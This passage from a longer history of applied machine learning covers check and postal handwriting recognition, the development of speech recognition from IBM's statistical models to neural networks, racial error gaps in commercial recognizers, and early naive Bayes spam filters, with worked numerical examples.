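NCR, which makes equipment for banks, built the system into its check readers. LeCun and colleagues write that several US banks had used it since June 1996. They give the volume as millions of checks a day in their abstract and results, but as millions a month in their introduction. The 1997 paper also gives millions a month, and mentions only one bank. Perhaps use grew between the two papers and nobody corrected the introduction.

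The figures from 1998 do not support the common claim that the system read more than 10 percent of all checks in the United States. The Federal Reserve's *Recent Payment Trends in the United States* (2007) gives totals of 49.5 billion checks for 1995 and 41.9 billion for 2000, or about 136 million and 115 million a day. Ten percent would therefore be 11 to 14 million checks a day. If "several million" a day means three to five million, the system's share was roughly 2 to 4 percent. At five million a month, it was about a tenth of 1 percent. The claim may have become true later, as NCR sold more machines and Americans wrote fewer checks.

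### The software that sorted the mail

LeNet learned from ZIP codes, but the Postal Service went on to use a different system across the country. The ZIP code training has led many accounts to say that LeNet sorted the nation's mail. Bell Labs did work with the Postal Service, and Law describes a formal partnership in 1993, when the Bell Labs researcher Craig Nohl told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that the system could read about three-quarters of handwritten ZIP codes and sent the rest to a person. Brian Tanton, a Lockheed Martin executive, writes in *Mailing Systems Technology* that postal computers could read only 2 percent of handwritten addresses in 1995, so LeNet can hardly have been sorting much of the mail by then.

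Lockheed Martin supplied the machines that the Postal Service eventually used to read handwritten addresses, which it named Remote Computer Readers. At first they worked only on letters that the ordinary sorting machines had failed to read. The sorter sprayed an identifying fluorescent barcode on each of these letters and sent an image of the address to the computer. About 30 minutes later the letter went through the sorter again, and the sorter used the barcode to match it with the computer's result.

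The breakthrough in reading handwriting came from the State University of New York at Buffalo. Its document-recognition center, CEDAR, had received $35 million from the Postal Service over 15 years, according to the University at Buffalo's *U.S. Postal Service Honors Cedar Staff Members* (1998). Parascript, a Colorado company, later joined Lockheed Martin to improve the software. In *Postal Service's upgrades of electronic mail readers exceed target goals*, Mayer reports that the Postal Service's manager for the technology credited all three organizations. SRI's *Postal address recognition* describes a separate upgrade in 1997 that improved the ordinary sorting machines. The mail was therefore not all sorted by a single program.

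An address is harder to find than the amount on a personal check because people write all over the envelope, but the address contains more clues. Saldarini explains in *Postal Service tests handwriting recognition system* that the software locates the address and then looks for combinations of city, state, ZIP code and street until it can assign an eleven-digit code. Suppose the last digit of a ZIP code could be a 1 or a 7, and the street name starts with "El" and ends in a scribble. If only one of the two ZIP codes contains a street starting with "El", the software can use a postal directory to identify both the ZIP code and the street.

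Govindaraju (2016), in *Reading the Handwriting on the Letter*, likewise describes the core of the Buffalo system as a word recognizer that works from a lexicon, or list of possible words. In an experiment with handwriting on pen computers, the Bell Labs group measured how much such a list can help. On a test set of 881 words, their software misread 17 percent without a dictionary, 3.2 percent with a dictionary of 25,461 words and 1.6 percent with one of 350 words. A directory of the streets in one ZIP code provides the same kind of short list.

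Govindaraju, who helped develop the Buffalo system, quotes a 2009 description of it as "learning-based". It was therefore a learned system, though not necessarily a neural network.

The sources give different dates for its success:

| Date | Handwritten addresses read by machine | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 2% | Mailing Systems Technology |
| 1997 | 2% | Mayer |
| After the 1997 rollout | 23% | Mailing Systems Technology |
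| 1998 | 52% | Mailing Systems Technology |
| February 1999 | 30–40% | Saldarini |
| July 1999 | about 53% | Mayer |
| About 2005 | 89% | Mailing Systems Technology |
| 2014 | 98% | Govindaraju |

Both dates for the 2 percent rate can be right if it hardly changed until the Buffalo software arrived. Tanton writes that Lockheed Martin tested the software at 20 sites in late 1996 and rolled it out nationally during 1997. Govindaraju's starting date of 1996 fits the test, and Saldarini's launch date, just before Christmas 1997, fits the end of the rollout. The 30 to 40 percent figure is harder to explain, but it may have been out of date. It came from a marketing executive at RAF, a company that had helped to tune the software. The same executive estimated that the technology had saved the Postal Service at least $90 million in its first year.

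All these percentages measure how many addresses the machines read, including those they misread. A person handles the letters that the software rejects, but a misread letter may go to the wrong town. *Testing and Evaluation of Real-Time Address Recognition Systems* treats the read rate and the error rate separately and proposes a test set of one million handwritten images from at least 120 postal sites. Checking the error rate requires someone to establish the right answer for each image, which was so expensive that the plan was to do it for only a smaller sample.

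### The people behind the readers

Human work went into the postal networks from the start. Law describes how the Postal Service collected, sorted and photographed the mail, and how its contractors separated the ZIP codes into single digits. Stray marks also had to be removed, and every digit scaled to the same size. LeCun's group called these steps "minimal preprocessing". Law argues that such language, along with comparisons to the brain, hid the clerical and technical work the networks depended on.

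This is a fair criticism of the publicity. A Bell Labs spokesman said in 1992 that the research would relieve people of drudgery, although the postal system still needed people to read whatever it rejected. The criticism is less fair to the group's later technical writing, in which LeCun and colleagues call separating characters one of the hardest problems in handwriting recognition, complain about the cost of labeling by hand, and include in their results the checks left to operators.

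When a machine cannot read the address on a piece of mail, it sends an image to a worker at a remote encoding center, perhaps on the other side of the country. The worker, known as a keyer, deciphers the address and types a short code. The first center opened in Salt Lake City in 1994, and the Postal Service had 55 within three years, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *The first and last of its kind* (2016). At one time the centers employed about 32,000 keyers.

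The Postal Record (2022), the magazine of the letter carriers' union, puts the keyers' average at 879 images an hour, or one every 4.1 seconds. Keyers take speed and accuracy tests twice a week. They work in silence, but after a probationary period they may listen to music or audiobooks through earphones. Some addresses are difficult for reasons that have little to do with handwriting. One envelope was addressed to "The yellow house across from the gas station and next to the drugstore." It had a ZIP code, so the keyer sent it to the local post office, hoping somebody there would recognize the house.

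The Postal Service intended the centers as a temporary measure, and in 1999 it was already planning to close nine of them. Keyers handled 19 billion letters in 1997 and 2 billion in 2014, according to Govindaraju's figures. Better software was part of the reason for the drop, but USPS's *The Postal Service’s digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024) also points to a big decline in handwritten letters. By 2024 the Salt Lake City center was the only one left, with more than 730 employees and about 2.3 million images a day.

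The remaining images are harder on average because the machines now read the easy ones. The center's manager told The Postal Record that keyers had also tagged images for artificial intelligence. Few other countries have such centers. Representatives of Canada Post once came to study the method but decided to require customers to print addresses instead.

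## Turning speech into text

The postal software could identify a scribbled street name by looking it up in a directory. Automatic speech recognition (ASR) needs such help even more, because people run their words together and many phrases sound alike. The method that made speech recognition practical came from IBM, which set up a speech group in 1972. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, Frederick Jelinek (2009) recalls that IBM feared its customers would one day have all the computing power they needed, and that somebody suggested speech recognition would use a lot more. Jelinek, an information theorist, took over the group late that summer.

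Most other researchers at the time tried to write down what linguists knew about sounds and grammar. One of their best systems, Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy, recognized 1,011 words, according to Soniox's *A brief history of speech recognition*, but only in sentences its grammar allowed. Jelinek's group estimated probabilities from data instead.

### Two models and one formula

A recognizer receives a sound A and has to find the words W that the speaker most probably said. IBM's researchers split this problem into two parts:

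best W = the W that maximizes P(A|W) × P(W)

The acoustic model estimates P(A|W), the probability that a person saying the words W would produce the sound A. The language model estimates P(W), the probability that anyone would say W at all. Bayes' rule, which justifies the split, also divides by the probability of the sound, but that number is the same for every candidate W, so it doesn't affect which one is most probable. Information theorists call this a noisy-channel problem, in which words enter a channel, a distorted signal comes out, and the receiver has to work out the original words. IBM later used the same formula for translation.

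A practical advantage of the split is that the language model needs only text, while the acoustic model needs transcribed recordings, which are expensive. According to Communications of the ACM, IBM's richest source of text was the legal documents from its own antitrust defense, 100 million words that it had already typed into computers.

The group expected to build the language model from English grammar. A linguist on the team, Stan Petrick, said, "Don't worry, I will just make a little grammar," but never did. They settled for trigrams, estimating the probability of each word from the two words before it. A program counts how often the three words occur in a row in the training text and divides by the count for the first two.

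Suppose a customer dictates "I need four candles", which sounds almost exactly like "I need fork handles". With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

| | four candles | fork handles |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first word after "I need" | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Probability of the second word after "need four" or "need fork" | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Language model (product of the two rows above) | 0.0002 | 0.00005 |
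| Acoustic model (ratio only) | 2 | 3 |
| Language model × acoustic model | 0.0004 | 0.00015 |

The sound fits "fork handles" slightly better, but people ask for four of something far more often than they mention forks, so "four candles" comes out 2.7 times as likely overall. A language model trained on a tool wholesaler's letters could easily reverse the result.

If "need four candles" never occurs in the training text, plain counts give it an estimated probability of zero, and the recognizer will get the sentence wrong however clearly the customer speaks. IBM fixed this with smoothing, which mixes the trigram estimate with estimates from shorter sequences. For example, the program might add 0.6 times the share of "candles" after "need four", 0.3 times its share after "four", and 0.1 times its share of all words. If those shares are 0, 0.001 and 0.00002, the smoothed probability is about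 0.0003, which is low, but a clear recording can still make up for it.

### Finding the best path through a word

The acoustic model has to recognize a word even though its speed varies each time someone says it. A hidden Markov model does this by treating a word as a chain of states, each standing for a speech sound or part of one. In every slice of time the speaker either stays in the current state or moves to the next, and each state has its own probabilities of producing various sounds. A slow speaker stays longer in each state. The recognizer has only the sounds and must infer the states from them.

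IBM's first system converted each hundredth of a second of speech into one of 200 symbols. A small example uses the word "no" and just two symbols, "hum" and "round". The first state, n, produces a hum with probability 0.8 and a round sound with probability 0.2. In the second state, oh, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. From n, the speaker stays with probability 0.6 or moves to oh with probability 0.4. From oh, the speaker stays with probability 0.8 or ends the word. The recognizer receives hum, round, hum, round. If the word starts in n and ends in oh, there are three possible paths. All three end the word in the same way, so the table omits that step.

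| Path | Moves | Sounds | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| n, oh, oh, oh | 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.030 |
| n, n, oh, oh | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.006 |
| n, n, n, oh | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.013 |

The first path is the most probable, so the second hum was probably just an untypical moment in the vowel.

A five-second sentence has 500 slices and far too many paths to list. The Viterbi algorithm, which also found the best reading of a check, keeps only the best path into each state at each slice. For example, two paths lead to oh in the third slice. Before the algorithm accounts for the third sound, the path that reached oh in the second slice has a probability of 0.179, and the path that enters it in the third has 0.038. Everything that follows multiplies both by the same numbers, so the algorithm can drop the second path permanently.

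To recognize a whole sentence, the software joins the word models end to end. Whenever a path enters a new word, the software multiplies the path's probability by the language model's probability for that word. Jelinek concedes that this search is not strictly optimal. A word's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all its paths, 0.049 in this example, but the Viterbi algorithm uses only the most probable path.

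The expectation-maximization algorithm removes the need to label the states by hand. It starts with rough probabilities, uses them to estimate which state produced each slice, recalculates the probabilities from those estimates, and repeats. In *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) called its introduction the biggest single advance in the field.

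Still without using a neural network, IBM later replaced the 200 symbols with Gaussian mixtures and modeled each speech sound separately depending on the sounds before and after it. With about 50 sounds, this would have required 125,000 models, so the group merged similar ones.

The group named its dictation system Tangora, after a typist who typed 147 words a minute in 1923. It recognized 5,000 words, but it needed training on each speaker's voice, and the speaker had to pause after every word. Jelinek recalls that it ran essentially in real time by 1984, while Communications of the ACM describes a mainframe that worked overnight on each sentence. Jelinek's account is probably more reliable because he led the project, though the two accounts may refer to different versions.

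### From operator calls to Siri

The first speech recognizer that most Americans encountered had a much smaller vocabulary. In March 1992 AT&T announced that speech recognition would replace 3,000 to 6,000 of its operators by the end of 1994, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Will Cut Up to a Third of Its Operators* (1992). After a caller dialed 0 and a long-distance number, the computer asked whether the call was collect, calling card, third-party or person-to-person, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *AT&T Operators Try to Pull Plug On Technology*. For a collect call, a recorded voice asked the recipient to say "yes" to accept the charges. A caller could say "operator" at any point to reach a person.

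The vocabulary was small, but callers also used words outside it. *Applications of Voice-Processing Technology in Telecommunications* gives the example "I'd like to make a collect call please", in which the recognizer needs only the word "collect". Picking out that word is called word spotting, and one way to do it is to add a catch-all model for all other speech, much like the check reader's "rubbish" class. It was harder to recognize that a caller had said something irrelevant. A consultant warned in the Los Angeles Times that if someone answered "I don't know", the system might detect "no" and hang up.

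AT&T said four out of five users in its Dallas trial rated the system good or excellent. It planned to close 21 of its 31 operator offices, and the operators' union accused it of using the announcement as a scare tactic in contract talks. By 1994, operator automation was worth well over $100 million a year to the industry.

The system was almost certainly not neural. In *Applications of Speech Recognition in the Area of Telecommunications*, Rabiner summed up what AT&T and others had learned by 1997 and named hidden Markov models with mixture densities as the best way to model speech sounds. Rabiner also explained why the early services asked callers to say so little. If a recognizer gets 0.5 percent of digits wrong and the errors are independent, it will get about 8 percent of 16-digit card numbers wrong. Rabiner estimated 10 percent or more, which would frustrate even customers who spoke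 clearly.

Jim and Janet Baker, two former members of Jelinek's group at IBM, brought dictation to home computers. As students at Carnegie Mellon, they had built a recognizer called Dragon, the only one in its government research program to use hidden Markov models. After working at IBM, they later founded their own company, which released Dragon NaturallySpeaking in 1997. Users no longer had to pause between words, but the program still used no neural network.

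Phone voice search followed about a decade later. Google added it to its iPhone app in 2008, and Microsoft offered it through Bing. A phone could send the sound to a data center, which could run a much larger recognizer than a home computer could. Hinton and colleagues report that both companies' systems scored sounds with Gaussian mixtures before the companies adopted neural networks.

Siri, which Apple built into the iPhone in 2011, also sent speech to a data center. Communications of the ACM places its recognizer in the same statistical tradition as IBM's and Dragon's. The recognizer only produced text, and other software then interpreted "wake me at seven" as a request to set an alarm. Apple switched Siri's speech recognition to a neural network in 2014.

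### Scoring sounds with a neural network

Researchers compare speech recognizers by their word error rate. They count the wrong, missing and added words in a transcript and divide the total by the number of words spoken. If someone says "I need four candles by Friday" and the software writes "I need fork handles Friday", two words are wrong and one is missing, so the rate is 3/6, or 50 percent. The rate can exceed 100 percent if the software adds many words.

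An early use of neural networks in speech recognition came around 1990, when Hervé Bourlard and Nelson Morgan trained a network with one hidden layer to estimate which hidden Markov state a speaker was in. They kept the rest of the recognizer as it was. The network estimated the probability of a state given the sound, but the hidden Markov model needed the probability of the sound given the state, so they divided the network's output by how common each state was in the training data. Suppose the network gives silence a probability of 0.5 and "sh" only 0.1, but silence makes up 30 percent of the data and "sh" 1 percent. Dividing gives 1.7 for silence and 10 for "sh", so "sh" is the better explanation of the sound.

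According to Hinton and colleagues, these hybrids were not good enough to seriously challenge Gaussian mixtures, and the computers and training methods of the time could not handle many hidden layers. In practice, neural networks mainly supplied extra features for the Gaussian mixtures.

In 2009, networks with several hidden layers began to do well on TIMIT, a small collection of recorded sentences, and Microsoft Research began working with Hinton's group at the University of Toronto. Their first large test used 24 hours of spoken requests to Bing's mobile search. The recordings included background music, hesitations and sloppy pronunciation. The network got 69.6 percent of sentences completely right, compared with 63.8 percent for a strong Gaussian system.

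Microsoft then tried the method on Switchboard, a standard collection of telephone conversations. The results help to explain why the early hybrids had failed:

| Acoustic model | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 27.4% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 29.4% |
| The same, with five slices of sound on either side as extra input | 25.7% |
| Network with seven hidden layers and the same input | 19.6% |

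The last two networks have the same number of weights, so the final improvement came from arranging them in more layers. The extra slices help because a speech sound depends on what comes before and after it. Gaussian mixtures gain much less from them because the usual kind works well only when its inputs are roughly independent, and neighboring slices are very similar. With better labels and the smallest weights removed, the deep network's error rate fell to 18.5 percent.

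Hinton and colleagues at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM compiled the results of several such comparisons. The figures are word error rates in percent, except Bing's, which are the percentages of sentences with any mistake.

| Task | Training data for the network | Neural network | Gaussian mixtures, same data | Gaussian mixtures, more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, first test set | 309 hours | 18.5 | 27.4 | 18.6 (2,000 hours) |
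| Switchboard, second test set | 309 hours | 16.1 | 23.6 | 17.1 (2,000 hours) |
| English broadcast news | 50 hours | 17.5 | 18.8 | |
| Bing voice search | 24 hours | 30.4 | 36.2 | |
| Google voice input | 5,870 hours | 12.3 | | 16.0 (far more than 5,870 hours) |
| YouTube | 1,400 hours | 47.6 | 52.3 | |

On Switchboard, the network cut errors by about a third and matched a Gaussian system trained on more than six times as much data. Errors fell by less than 10 percent on broadcast news and YouTube, and nearly half the words in the YouTube transcripts were still wrong. The researchers were testing their own networks, but several of the baselines were their employers' best systems, which specialists had tuned for years. This makes their results more convincing than Nestor's, which came from comparing its fraud detector with a set of crude rules.

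The older systems also helped train their replacements. Training a network required a label giving the right state for every slice, and a Gaussian system supplied these labels by matching recordings to their transcripts.

Speed was another obstacle, because a network uses nearly all its weights on every slice of audio. One network took 1.6 seconds to process a second of speech, which is too slow for live dictation. Storing each weight in eight bits and using special processor instructions cut this to 0.21 seconds with no loss of accuracy. In the Google test, which used recordings from the live service, errors fell by 23 percent. When Google gave Android a neural acoustic model in 2012, a separate language model still chose between phrases that sound alike, such as "four candles" and "fork handles".

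### One network for the whole job

The networks in the Bing and Google tests took in eleven slices at a time, about a tenth of a second of sound, and could not use anything earlier. A recurrent network feeds some of its results from one slice into its calculation for the next, so earlier sounds can affect how it treats later ones.

Training still required a label for every slice. Connectionist temporal classification, which Alex Graves and colleagues introduced in 2006, removed this requirement. At each slice the network outputs either a letter or a blank. A fixed rule then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks, so "n n _ o o" and "n _ _ o _" both become "no". To produce "noon", the network must output a blank between the two o's. Training raises the combined probability of all sequences that reduce to the correct transcript, so nobody has to mark when each letter occurred.

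The recurrent network that Sak and colleagues described for Android dictation in 2015 used this method. It output speech sounds rather than letters, so it still needed a pronunciation model and a language model. End-to-end systems replace all these parts with one model that goes directly from sound to text, as *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) explains. In one such design, the recurrent neural network transducer, part of the network takes the text written so far as input and learns which letters are likely to come next.

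In March 2019 Google put a transducer into the Gboard keyboard on its Pixel phones, at first only for American English. The compressed model took up about 80 megabytes and ran entirely on the phone, so people could dictate without a connection and without sending their voices to a data center. One drawback is that a single network of this kind learns from transcribed speech, whereas IBM's language model could learn from any text.

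### Errors for Black and white speakers

Google announced a word error rate of 4.9 percent in 2017, down from 8.5 percent a year earlier, according to Built In. Such averages depend on whose speech a company tests. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested the commercial services of Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They took 2,141 short clips from each group, matched by speaker age, gender and clip length, and scored the services against transcripts by human experts.

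Averaged over the five services, the word error rate was 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. Microsoft's service was the most accurate, with error rates of 27 and 15 percent, and Apple's was the least, with 45 and 23 percent. Black men had the highest average error rate of any group, 41 percent, compared with 30 percent for Black women. More than half the words were wrong in 23 percent of the transcripts for Black speakers and 1.6 percent of those for white speakers, an error level at which a transcript could be considered useless.

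The researchers then looked for the part of the recognizer that caused the gap. Missing vocabulary could not explain it, since about 98.7 percent of the words that each group spoke appeared somewhere in Google's output, and the other services had similar results. The companies' language models were not available, so the researchers used public ones such as OpenAI's GPT-2 as stand-ins. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of plausible next words, which Jelinek's group had devised to measure how hard a recognition task is. GPT-2's average perplexity was 45 for the Black speakers and 55 for the white speakers, so the Black speakers' words were easier to predict.

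That left the acoustic models. The researchers found 206 matched pairs in which a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had said the same short phrase, such as "and my mother was a".

| Service | Black speakers | White speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 28% | 12% |
| IBM | 21% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 8% |
| Google | 17% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 13% | 7% |

The words in each pair are the same, so the difference must come from pronunciation or from the recordings. The researchers attribute the difference to companies training their acoustic models on too few Black speakers.

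This is good evidence that pronunciation alone can produce a large gap, but it does not rule out a contribution from the language models. Phrases that both groups say word for word contain little of the grammar that distinguishes African American English. GPT-2's perplexity was 305 for "he a pastor", which one of the speakers said, and 67 for "he's a pastor". The lower average perplexity for Black speakers may be partly because they used fewer different words. *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) also cites a later finding by Martin and Tang of more errors in sentences with the habitual "be", as in "she be working".

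Some of the difference the study found could also be regional, because all the Black speakers lived in the East and all the white speakers in California. Among the Black speakers, though, errors rose with the use of dialect. The median error rate was 20 percent in Rochester, New York, where speakers used the fewest dialect features, and 38 percent in Princeville, North Carolina, where they used the most. The Princeville interviews were also the oldest and the only ones recorded on cassette tape, which may have raised the error rate there.

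*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) avoids the regional problem by comparing only speakers from the Pacific Northwest. Across four services, the average error rate was 20 percent for African American speakers and 15 percent for white speakers. Apple's and Google's rates were each ten points higher for African Americans, and Amazon's was two points higher. IBM's rate was 21 percent for both groups, although the study describes the gaps as consistent across systems. For Chicano speakers, IBM's rate was 35 percent. The overall gap is smaller than in 2020, but the recordings are different, so this does not show that the services have become fairer.

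Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, found that recognition errors also made African American users feel like outsiders. Newer training methods alone may not solve the problem. According to *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026), African American English makes up at most 0.18 percent of the documents in open collections of training text, and common quality filters remove it more often than mainstream American English.

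### Speech recognition in 2025 and 2026

*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the most widely used public comparison, which covered 86 systems in March 2026. The best, from the Canadian company Cohere, had an average word error rate of 5.42 percent on short English recordings that ranged from audiobooks to business meetings. On longer recordings, the best average was 7.32 percent. The longer recordings include the interviews from which Koenecke and colleagues drew their Black speakers, but the published average does not show the systems' error rates on those interviews separately.

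*A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* reports that by November 2026 the best average error rate on short recordings was about 4.4 percent. The leading system got about 2 percent of words wrong in read speech and 5 to 12 percent in spontaneous speech. In 2005 the best systems had error rates of 20 to 30 percent, though on different tests. Error rates still depend heavily on the test, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026) reports a rate of 1.7 percent on another index.

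The open systems on the leaderboard all use neural networks, but some again use a separate language model. In March 2026, six of the ten most accurate systems combined a network that processes the sound with a large language model already trained on huge amounts of text. Like IBM's recognizer, they can therefore draw on text that nobody read aloud.

Recognition has also become cheap. Microsoft's *MAI-Transcribe-2.5* (2026) transcribes speech in 65 languages for 10 cents per hour of audio. In a July 2026 test by the app maker Inscribe, Apple's newest built-in recognizer for phones and laptops got 2.12 percent of words wrong in clear audiobook recordings, compared with 9.02 percent for its predecessor.

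Conversations with several speakers remain much harder. *MS-Bench* (2026) reports error rates of 19 and 23 percent for two specialized systems, excluding mistakes about who was speaking when. In *Decoding disparities*, a study of nurses' visits to patients at home, Amazon's general transcription service had an average error rate of 59 percent. The median for Whisper, a recognizer that OpenAI released in 2022, was 84 percent, although a later version has an error rate of 7.44 percent on the leaderboard's short recordings. Some of the difference arises because the study counted correctly recognized words as errors if the software assigned them to the wrong person.

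A wrong digit in a phone number also adds no more to the word error rate than a missing "the", so a recognizer with a low rate can still make serious mistakes. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) tested recognizers on 300 workplace recordings containing 1,482 items such as phone numbers, file paths and email addresses. Whisper and a system from the chipmaker Nvidia both had word error rates near 10 percent, but Whisper got 87 percent of these items right and Nvidia's system 79 percent.

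## Filtering spam

Unlike people who use dictation software, spammers try to make the software fail, and they rewrite their messages when a filter starts catching them. *Stopping Spam*, by Goodman, Heckerman and Rounthwaite, dates the first spam email to 1978, when a marketing representative at Digital Equipment Corporation advertised a new computer to about 400 people on the Arpanet, a forerunner of the internet. By 2005, unwanted advertising made up more than two thirds of all email.

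### Why rules and blocklists wore out

Early filters blocked messages containing words such as "Viagra" or "unsubscribe". They also blocked some wanted mail and missed new spellings. MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003) gives "V1agra" and "un$ubscribe" as examples of such spellings.

Simple rules work at first. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) reports that looking for the word "click" caught 79.7 percent of a collection of spam and flagged only 1.2 percent of wanted mail. But after about six months of writing such rules, Graham, a programmer, found that the last few percent of spam were very hard to catch and that stricter rules flagged more wanted mail.

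Mail servers also used blocklists of the network addresses that spam came from. A server can refuse mail from a listed address without reading it, which saves computing time. But spammers rented home computers that other criminals had infected with viruses, and moved to addresses that were not yet listed. A blocklist can also block legitimate mail, such as when a company takes over an address that a spammer once used.

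### Naive Bayes

IBM's speech group used Bayes' rule to find the most probable words behind a sound. A spam filter can use the same rule to decide between two classes of mail:

P(spam | words) = P(words | spam) × P(spam) ÷ P(words)

The formulas for spam and wanted mail both divide by P(words), so dividing the first by the second cancels that term and leaves the odds of spam against wanted mail. A program can't estimate P(words | spam), the probability that a spam message contains exactly these words, by counting messages, because few repeat each other word for word.

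Naive Bayes gets around this with an assumption. Among spam messages, the presence of one word makes no other word more or less likely, and the same holds among wanted messages. The probability of the whole message is then the product of the probabilities of its words:

odds of spam = (spam messages ÷ wanted messages) × ratio for the first word × ratio for the second word × …

Each ratio is the share of spam that contains the word, divided by the share of wanted mail that contains it. A full version also accounts for absent words, but the following example leaves them out.

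Suppose a filter has learned from 400 spam and 600 wanted messages, and "Claim your prize tonight" arrives. The counts are invented.

| Word | Spam messages with it | Wanted messages with it | Ratio after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| claim | 60 | 8 | 10.15 |
| your | 300 | 330 | 1.36 |
| prize | 59 | 5 | 14.98 |
| tonight | 0 | 35 | 0.0416 |

None of the 400 spam messages contains "tonight", so with plain counts a spammer could get anything through by adding that one word. Smoothing prevents this, as it did in IBM's language model. Here the filter adds one to every count and two to every total, so the share of spam with "tonight" becomes 1/402. The odds are

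(400 ÷ 600) × 10.15 × 1.36 × 14.98 × 0.0416 ≈ 5.7

which means a probability of 5.7 ÷ 6.7, or about 85 percent. A word that appears in neither class would get a ratio of 1.5 merely because there are fewer spam messages than wanted ones, so it is better to leave such words out.

The independence assumption is false. Spam that mentions a prize usually asks the reader to claim it, so the two words provide overlapping evidence. If every message with "prize" also contained "claim", the second word would add nothing, and the true probability would be 36 percent instead of 85. Naive Bayes therefore tends to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. It can still sort mail well, because that only requires most messages' probabilities to fall on the correct side of the threshold.

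Adding the logarithms of the ratios gives the same answer as multiplying the ratios, so naive Bayes computes a weighted sum, like the single unit in the first spam example, with a weight of 2.3 for "claim" and −3.2 for "tonight". But it sets each weight by counting, ignoring the other words. Logistic regression adjusts all the weights together, so it can reduce the weights of words that provide overlapping evidence.

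### The filters of 1998 and 2002

In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (1998), Sahami, Dumais and colleagues at Stanford and Microsoft Research objected to hand-written rules partly because a rule gives only a yes or no, with no degree of confidence. They trained a naive Bayes filter on 1,538 messages and tested it on 251 later ones. Besides words, they gave it about 35 phrases, such as "FREE!" and "be over 21", and about 20 other features, most of which they had thought up in one short meeting. These included the time of arrival, since most junk came at night, and the share of the subject line made up of symbols. The filter kept the 500 most informative features and flagged a message only if its probability of being junk exceeded 99.9 percent.

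The percentages they published correspond to these counts:

| Features | Junk missed, out of 175 | Wanted mail flagged, out of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 10 | 5 |
| Words and phrases | 10 | 4 |
| Words, phrases and other features | 3 | 0 |

The last row is limited evidence, because a filter that wrongly flags 3 percent of wanted mail would still have about a one in ten chance of classifying all 76 wanted messages correctly. When the researchers split junk into pornographic and other junk, the share of junk the filter caught fell from 94 to 77 percent, partly because each class had fewer examples.

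The test messages came from saved folders, which left out mail that people had read and deleted. For a more realistic test, the researchers trained the filter on one user's mail from the previous year and ran it on all 222 messages of the following week. It caught 36 of 45 junk messages and wrongly flagged 3 of 177 wanted ones. One of the three was a junk message that somebody had forwarded with the words "Check out this spam...", and the other two were news stories about hype in the search-engine business. Sahami and colleagues concluded that the user would have lost nothing important and that the filter was practical for commercial use. That conclusion was generous, because the filter flagged 1.7 percent of wanted mail, more than 30 times the rate that Google claimed for Gmail in 2015.

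Graham wrote a similar filter to try out a new programming language. He told Haskins in an interview that the idea was not new, but his version was easy to implement, and MCPmag credits the essay about it with dramatically changing the fight against spam. Early in the development of version 1.3, Mozilla added a junk-mail classifier to its mail program that also used naive Bayes.

Graham collected about 4,000 spam and 4,000 wanted messages and counted every word, including those in the headers and formatting code. To make it less likely to flag wanted mail, the filter doubles the word counts from wanted messages. A word that occurs 100 times in spam and 10 times in wanted mail therefore gets a spam probability of 100 ÷ (100 + 20), or 0.83, instead of 0.91. A new word gets 0.4 because Graham reasoned that spam usually uses familiar words. The filter combines the fifteen words with probabilities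 furthest from 0.5 and flags the message if the result exceeds 0.9.

Graham's filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and flagged no wanted mail. The counts also revealed signs of spam that he had not thought of in six months of writing rules, such as "ff0000", the code for bright red, which was as good a sign as any pornographic word.

These results come from a filter trained and tested on one person's mail. Graham recommended a personal filter for everyone, but a programmer's mail may be unusually easy to tell from spam because it is full of words like "Lisp", a programming language. The filter also let through an advertisement because it mentioned the languages Perl and Python.

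Graham asked how much of a human reader's work a program could do "short of AI", but spam filters later came up in a survey about recognizing AI and in discussions of EU law on AI.

### The cost of a lost message

If a filter puts a wanted message in the spam folder, the reader may miss a job offer. Graham thought that, for most users, losing wanted mail was about ten times as bad as receiving spam.

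Let p be the probability that a message is spam, and suppose a false positive is k times as bad as a missed spam. Flagging the message does less expected harm than delivering it when

p > (1 − p) × k, which is the same as p > k ÷ (k + 1)

If k is 10, the threshold is 0.91, close to the 0.9 Graham used. The 1998 threshold of 99.9 percent implies that losing a wanted message is 999 times as bad as receiving a junk one. But Sahami and colleagues did not believe that naive Bayes gave accurate probabilities, and they chose 99.9 percent after looking at the scores it produced. "Claim your prize tonight", which scored 85 percent, would reach the inbox under either threshold.

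Graham pointed out that false positives also become more dangerous as filters improve, because people stop checking a spam folder that almost never contains anything they want.

### What large mail providers added

An email provider with millions of users can compare what each sender sends to all of them. *The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes how Gmail did this in about 2007. The system kept running counts of spam and wanted mail for every sending address and domain, and used them to calculate a reputation score. It flagged messages from the worst sources immediately and passed the other sources' scores to the rest of the filter.

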